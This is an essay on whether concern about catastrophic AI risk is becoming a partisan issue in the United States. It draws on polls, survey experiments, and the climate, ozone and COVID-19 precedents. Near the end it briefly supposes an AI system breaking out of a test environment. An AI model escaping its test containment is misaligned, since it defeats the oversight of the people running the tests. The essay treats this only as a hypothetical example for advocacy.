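The gap between Democrats and Republicans is by far the widest when a question names two politicians. But in the survey that compared Harris with Trump, the 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among eight policy areas. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. More people said Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump on AI than on any other area.

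The gaps are narrowest on questions about a broad goal, a forecast about jobs and, in one of the two polls, the pace of development. They are wider on questions that mention foreign governments or the Trump administration's record. This is at best suggestive evidence that Democrats and Republicans differed less over whether AI is dangerous than over who should deal with it. The polls ran in different months, and the two most direct questions about danger and pace, both from September, have gaps of 11 and 22 points. The table does not show one opinion changing over the year.

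### Polls by advocacy groups

Groups that want stricter AI rules have paid for many of the polls that show the broadest agreement. One such poll, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes. The examples gave people a reason to agree before they had thought of one, and someone can say AI "could" be misused while considering it unlikely.

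Leading wording can also hide a partisan gap. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. The question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A Republican could choose it for that reason and still reject the same policy if a pollster called it regulation.

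These polls are still useful. The institute surveyed an ordinary sample of about 1,000 people, and its finding of broad support for caution fits with other polls. Fox News, which has no such cause to promote, also found that majorities in every group preferred caution to getting ahead of countries like China. But Republicans in the Fox News poll were more willing than Democrats to forge ahead, a difference that the institute's poll didn't show. An industry group could push answers the other way by describing regulation as helping China.

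### AI scientists and climate scientists

Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and two colleagues compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a national probability sample, which is drawn at random rather than from volunteers. Respondents judged each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in June 2025, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center summarized it in *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

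People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as people became more familiar with AI. Views of AI scientists differed less by party than views of the other two groups. Walter concluded that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

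His caution was sensible, because the surveys ended before most of the events that might have politicized AI. They were also taken while Republicans' greater concern about AI was disappearing and Democrats' concern was growing. The gap passed through zero as it moved from −13 to +7, and a survey taken at that point can make a reversal in progress look like lasting agreement.

The study also measured people's opinions of AI scientists rather than their beliefs about the danger of AI. People who distrust climate scientists usually doubt that climate change is a problem, but people may consider AI scientists reckless because they believe AI is dangerous. A small partisan gap in trust therefore can't establish that the parties agree about the risk, either in 2025 or in late 2026.

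### Speeches about AI without party labels

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how political messages about AI affect people's views. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. They randomly assigned most participants to read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, and the rest to read no statement.

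The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the answers of people who read no statement and how each statement changed those answers.

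| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The statements moved policy views in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to act. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share choosing the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues call this a reduction in polarization and suggest it explains why politicians had avoided the subject. A politician gains little from a speech that makes voters more moderate and less active.

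The pessimistic statement, the one most like a warning, did not reduce mobilization, so the researchers' summary that politicizing AI reduces it is too broad. All the effects on petitions were small, and only about 3% of participants signed one on the website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again a couple of months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared. The discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

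Polarization in this experiment refers to how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, whichever party they belonged to, so it is different from a partisan gap. The politician had no party and talked about jobs, so participants could not learn to associate worry about AI with Democrats or Republicans. The experiment did not test what happens when a president tells his supporters that fear of an AI takeover is a hoax.

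To find out, researchers could show Americans the same warning about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to a Republican, a Democrat or both. Some participants would also read Trump's reply. If Republicans who read the reply became less likely to believe the warning, and Democrats more likely, a cue from Trump could explain some of the gap that pollsters found in September. Researchers would have to repeat the interviews months later, because the effects of the 2024 statements did not last that long.

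## How far the climate comparison holds for AI

Nobody has tested whether Trump's hoax claim changed Republicans' minds about AI, but climate change is the obvious precedent for what could follow. The account of climate politics that best fits the evidence is that donors and activists put pressure on Republican officeholders, the two parties' leaders sent opposing signals, and voters followed their own party's leaders. Republicans came to distrust the experts, and legislation stalled. The table compares AI with climate change at each of these steps.

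| Link in the climate case | AI by November 2026 | Does AI show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry money mostly opposed regulation | AI money funded both sides of the election fight | Mostly the opposite |
| Party leaders sent opposing signals | Trump calls takeover warnings a hoax, but few other Republican leaders do | Yes, in an early form |
| Voters' beliefs moved far apart | Democrats have become the more worried party, by a modest margin | Cannot yet be judged |
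| One party came to distrust the experts | Views of AI scientists differed little by party in 2025 | Cannot yet be judged |
| Party division blocked legislation | Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but has not voted on one either | Cannot yet be judged |

### Money, leaders and voters

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs that want stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the midterms, and those that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Other counts put Leading the Future's network alone at about $37 million, which would narrow the stricter side's lead but not reverse it. On climate lobbying, by contrast, the big industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. AI companies may have a similar advantage in lobbying, which these election totals don't include.

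The donors' other political gifts look more like the climate case. Miller and colleagues reported that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. That is more than twice what their firm gave Leading the Future. But Elon Musk, who spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. A donor's party is therefore a poor guide to the donor's views on AI risk, though voters who hear only that technology billionaires fund Republicans may not notice that those views differ.

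Other Republican leaders' reluctance to repeat Trump's hoax claim offers limited reassurance. Most Republican messages during George W. Bush's presidency did not cast doubt on climate science either, yet the parties' voters moved apart. Democratic messages were much more consistent, with between 90% and 100% of those in the news since the 1990s endorsing climate science or action, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Democrats do not yet agree that widely about AI. If they did, voters might split even if Republican messages stayed mixed.

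The partisan gaps on AI's danger and pace in 2026 were about as wide as the gaps on global warming in 2001, but AI need not follow the same path. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) cites research showing that Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola while Obama was president. People may worry more about a danger when they distrust the president who has to deal with it. Concern about AI fits this pattern, since Republicans worried more under Biden and Democrats worry more under Trump. If that is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. Concern about climate change did not fit the pattern, because Republicans became less worried after Obama took office.

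### Experts who disagree

Scientists agree much more about global warming than about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They have measured the warming and identified its cause, while predictions of an AI catastrophe concern systems that nobody has built yet. People therefore have better grounds for doubting these predictions than for doubting global warming, and a politician who wants to dismiss them can easily find a qualified expert who agrees.

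However, disagreement among experts does not necessarily divide the parties. According to the Breakthrough Institute, a separate study by Merkley found that a dissenting expert challenged the mainstream view in only 17% of climate articles that featured an expert, compared with roughly 40% for genetically modified food and nuclear energy. Yet genetically modified food has never divided Democrats and Republicans as climate change has. Politicians' statements about an issue seem to affect partisan division more than how often experts disagree in the news.

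### Why AI bills have stalled

AI legislation has stalled partly for reasons that have little to do with voters' beliefs about the danger. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026), written after the midterms, points out that Trump can still veto any federal bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill could have majority support from both parties and still fail.

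Some people who want stricter rules also oppose the available compromises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had proposed national AI rules with Jay Obernolte. In *The Flood*, Leicht reports that the ads attacked preemption and linked it to murders and school shootings, but did not discuss whether her proposal would make AI safer. He thinks the group's allies expect to get a better deal later. They may be right, but if a bill fails because its natural supporters are holding out, that would not be evidence that the parties are splitting over AI as they did over climate.

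### Visible incidents and local grievances

There are good reasons to expect less denial of AI risk than there was of climate change. Climate change never had an event like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which two members of Congress from different parties cited within two months as a reason for a bill. Warming takes decades to measure, and no single storm proves it. The heads of several leading AI companies, including Musk, also supported a slower pace. But frequent incidents could make people used to them, and a hack that does limited damage may persuade some people that the larger warnings are exaggerated.

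Data centers give people a local reason to care about AI. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how environmentalism became partisan, thinks local issues produce unusual alliances because national leaders haven't told people which side to take. He argues in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that the environmental movement lost this advantage in the late 1980s, when it shifted its attention from polluted air and proposed dams to the global climate.

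The November ballot measures fit his argument, since voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41. But 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only added an approval process or zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders responded to the results by calling for a national ban. A local complaint about a data center can therefore quickly become a national party dispute.

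### If Democrats come to own the issue

Between 2020 and 2024, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centers. In the 2026 campaign, 659 did, and 387 attacked the big technology companies, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) ("Defeat for the AI giants"), an Israeli article based on Politico's reporting. Miller and colleagues reported that, after the election, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests".

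Merkley and Stecula's finding about climate change predicts that Republicans will recoil from warnings about AI if they hear them mostly from Democrats. Politicians who want AI regulated would then cause the backlash themselves, even if the industry spent nothing. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, argues that AI safety is already starting to look like a left-wing cause, and that bipartisanship is unstable because opponents will actively try to destroy it.

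The prediction may not fully apply, because Democrats mostly campaigned against companies and data centers. A Republican could react by defending data centers and still fear losing control of AI. Conservative Republicans' concern about AI in daily life had fallen by June 2026, before the general-election campaign, so messages from that campaign can't explain the drop. The evidence would be better if Republicans' belief in catastrophic risk fell after Democrats warned about it, especially among Republicans who follow politics closely.

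Some commenters on the LessWrong essay would welcome an alliance with the left, which already distrusts corporate power. Another replied that many people on the left regard AI as a scam. They could support a strict law for other reasons, but they reject the premise that AI will be powerful enough to threaten humanity. AI safety could then become associated with Democrats without convincing all of them.

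### Ozone

Companies used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two scientists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Within weeks a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to a Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*. The company led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986 (Smith 1998).

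In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. It also said that substitutes could be available in about five years if companies had an incentive to produce them. DuPont stood to gain from regulation because CFCs were becoming less profitable and limits would create a market for replacements (Maxwell 1997). Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty.

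President Reagan's cabinet disagreed about the treaty. In early 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies reopened basic questions about the science, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). One White House aide complained that the administration could end up allied with Germany's Green Party. The president's Council of Economic Advisers had also been skeptical of regulation, but in May it estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits roughly 100 times the costs.

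Reagan overruled the dissenters in June, and the White House kept his decision quiet. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol that September. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. Later that month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether, a decision that one environmental lawyer called a "late conversion" in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

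DuPont's change of position is a useful answer to the charge that AI companies warn of danger because they would profit from regulation. DuPont was partly pursuing the market for substitutes, but anyone who dismissed the threat to the ozone layer for that reason would have been wrong.

### COVID-19

Gadarian and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults from March 20 to 23, 2020, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Democrats were already 17 points more likely than Republicans to avoid contact with others, 19 points more likely to have looked for information about the virus and 12 points more likely to have quarantined. These figures adjust for age, income, education, state and how urban a person's county was. The differences between the parties were almost always larger than those between people earning $50,000 and people earning $150,000.

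The survey can't prove that party leaders caused the differences, and some respondents may have described their behavior in a way that suited their party. But later research in *A tale of two pandemics* found that the gaps lasted. The Breakthrough Institute's essay adds that some Republican leaders first called the virus a hoax or compared it to flu, then reversed course as the situation worsened, and Republican voters shifted with them. The parties' messages later diverged again.

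Canada had no comparable party split at first. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April. After accounting for ideology and demographics, they found no significant differences between supporters of the three main parties in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they practiced social distancing. They also read 1,260 tweets about the virus by members of Parliament and found none that played down the danger. In the United States, researchers could tell a member of Congress's party from the content of a tweet about COVID-19 76% of the time, according to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*.

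Ideology still mattered in Canada, even though leaders agreed about the virus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most left-wing Canadians rated the threat at 0.87 and the most right-wing at 0.71. But most people on both sides considered the virus serious.

### What separated the two cases

COVID-19 was far more visible than the thinning of the ozone layer, yet Americans still split over it by party. Visibility does not reliably prevent such a split, which is a reason not to expect too much from AI incidents. Agreement among party leaders has better support as an explanation for why some issues avoid a split, because Canadians and Americans faced the same virus in the same weeks, but leaders agreed only in Canada. The comparison is imperfect, since American voters were further apart to begin with and the two countries had different outbreaks. The Canadian survey also covers only a few days early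 in the pandemic.

Controlling the virus was also far more disruptive than phasing out CFCs, because it meant closing schools and businesses rather than changing the chemicals in a refrigerator. Reagan's environmental chief, Lee Thomas, told TIME that the president became especially supportive once it was clear that businesses backed the treaty and alternatives had a market.

AI falls between these cases. Safety rules for the most advanced models would directly affect only a few companies, as the CFC limits did. But those companies have no substitute that would preserve all the profits they expect if they stopped developing more powerful models. Many Republicans also think a slowdown would help China. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that the first remedies people proposed for both climate change and AI were very burdensome. Better solar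 panels made it cheaper to cut emissions, and better methods of controlling AI could make safety cheaper too.

The threat of domestic regulation also helped the ozone treaty. Officials expected that without a treaty, courts would force the government to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which would hurt American companies. State AI laws could put similar pressure on AI companies to accept a national standard. Congress would remove that pressure if it overrode those laws before agreeing on a standard.

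The condition most clearly missing for AI is a Republican president who keeps his party from denying the danger. Reagan let skeptics argue in private and then overruled them. Trump publicly called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax, though two weeks later he promoted an accord on AI safeguards. Republican leaders' changes of position on COVID-19 also show that the signals leaders send their party can shift.

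### Proposals for keeping party out of it

Heninger mainly advises AI safety advocates to make allies in both parties and to keep trying even after an issue starts to look partisan. He thinks Al Gore could have made his 2006 film less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain. The discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a series of posts on AI policy, includes the stricter rule of endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. It calls President Biden's executive order on AI a mistake because only one party supported it.

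The experiments give some support to pairing messengers from both parties, since a sign of agreement between the parties weakened Republicans' reaction against Democratic messages. But one joint appearance is probably not enough. Newt Gingrich's advertisement with Nancy Pelosi did not close the partisan gap on climate, and he later disowned it. Messengers have to be able to keep repeating the message without losing their standing in their own party. Requiring sponsors from both parties also lets either party stop advocates from supporting a good bill by refusing to sponsor it.

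People who have changed their minds may be especially persuasive. The Breakthrough Institute's essay describes a 2019 study in which people read arguments by Mark Lynas, a former opponent of genetically modified food. Reading his old argument and then his new one improved their opinions of it more than a purely scientific argument did. An investor who dismissed AI risk but changed his mind after the Hugging Face hack would be a close equivalent to Lynas.

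Telling people that experts agree is less promising. In Bolsen and Druckman's climate experiment, such a message changed people's own beliefs less than it changed what they thought scientists believed. With AI, it would also be false to say that experts agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Advocates could honestly make narrower claims, such as that an AI system broke out of a test environment, if independent investigators from different political backgrounds had confirmed it.

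Heninger also warns against mixing evidence with policy, because people who reject the policy may start to doubt the facts. One answer is for the people who test AI systems to publish their results without recommending a law. This should reduce solution aversion, though readers may still guess which laws the results would support. Testers must also judge which dangers matter when they decide what to test.

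The ozone case suggests a limit to this advice. The Council of Economic Advisers examined the danger and the cost of the remedy together, and its analysis helped sway undecided officials. Hiding a remedy makes little sense if it is cheap and the audience fears it will be expensive.

Heninger and the LessWrong essay both recommend that AI safety groups stay out of unrelated disputes, such as abortion or the Middle East. This seems sensible because each extra position drives away some potential supporters. But it would not fully protect the groups, because opponents can still search for the opinions of the groups' allies and donors, as happened with the memo about effective altruism in the Trump White House.

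Heninger bases much of his advice on the history of one movement, and he cautions against learning too much from it. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* finds "critical flaws" in the report behind his advice. The experiments and the Canadian survey independently support the recommendation to work with both parties. The claim that environmentalists could have avoided the split by choosing different allies is much harder to test.

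### The case for a party fight

Party conflict can draw attention to an issue that would otherwise be neglected. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran as major factors in their midterm vote than cited AI and data centers. A party that campaigns on AI has a reason to keep working on it after the election. Its committee chairs can also demand documents and testimony from AI companies without the president's signature, and might uncover evidence that would persuade people in both parties. Some activists interviewed for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* want to use the climate movement's methods for winning broad public support.

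Merkley and Stecula accept that there is often a tradeoff between getting attention for an issue and keeping politics out of it. A campaign that offends nobody may fail to reduce the danger. On this view, advocates should support the party that is willing to act and try to help it win elections.

Climate policy is the best example of this strategy, and also a warning. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. Republicans cut many of its tax credits in 2025, in the same budget bill that had once contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Democrats could pass the 2022 law because special rules let the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority. Most safety requirements for AI developers would not qualify, so they would need 60 votes.

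Heninger argues that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and left policy changing with each president, without making environmentalism more popular. But this comparison may exaggerate the harm from partisanship. Congress tends to deal with easier problems first, and problems with cheap remedies are less likely to divide the parties. The ozone treaty may have passed because its remedy was cheap, in which case keeping climate change out of party politics would not have produced a similar result.

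Parties can also fight over an issue without disagreeing about whether it exists. Republicans and Democrats argue about inflation in elections, but neither party denies that prices rise. A Republican who promised to protect children and prevent China from getting dangerous models could compete on AI safety with a Democrat who promised to restrain technology billionaires. Voters would hear about the danger from both candidates.
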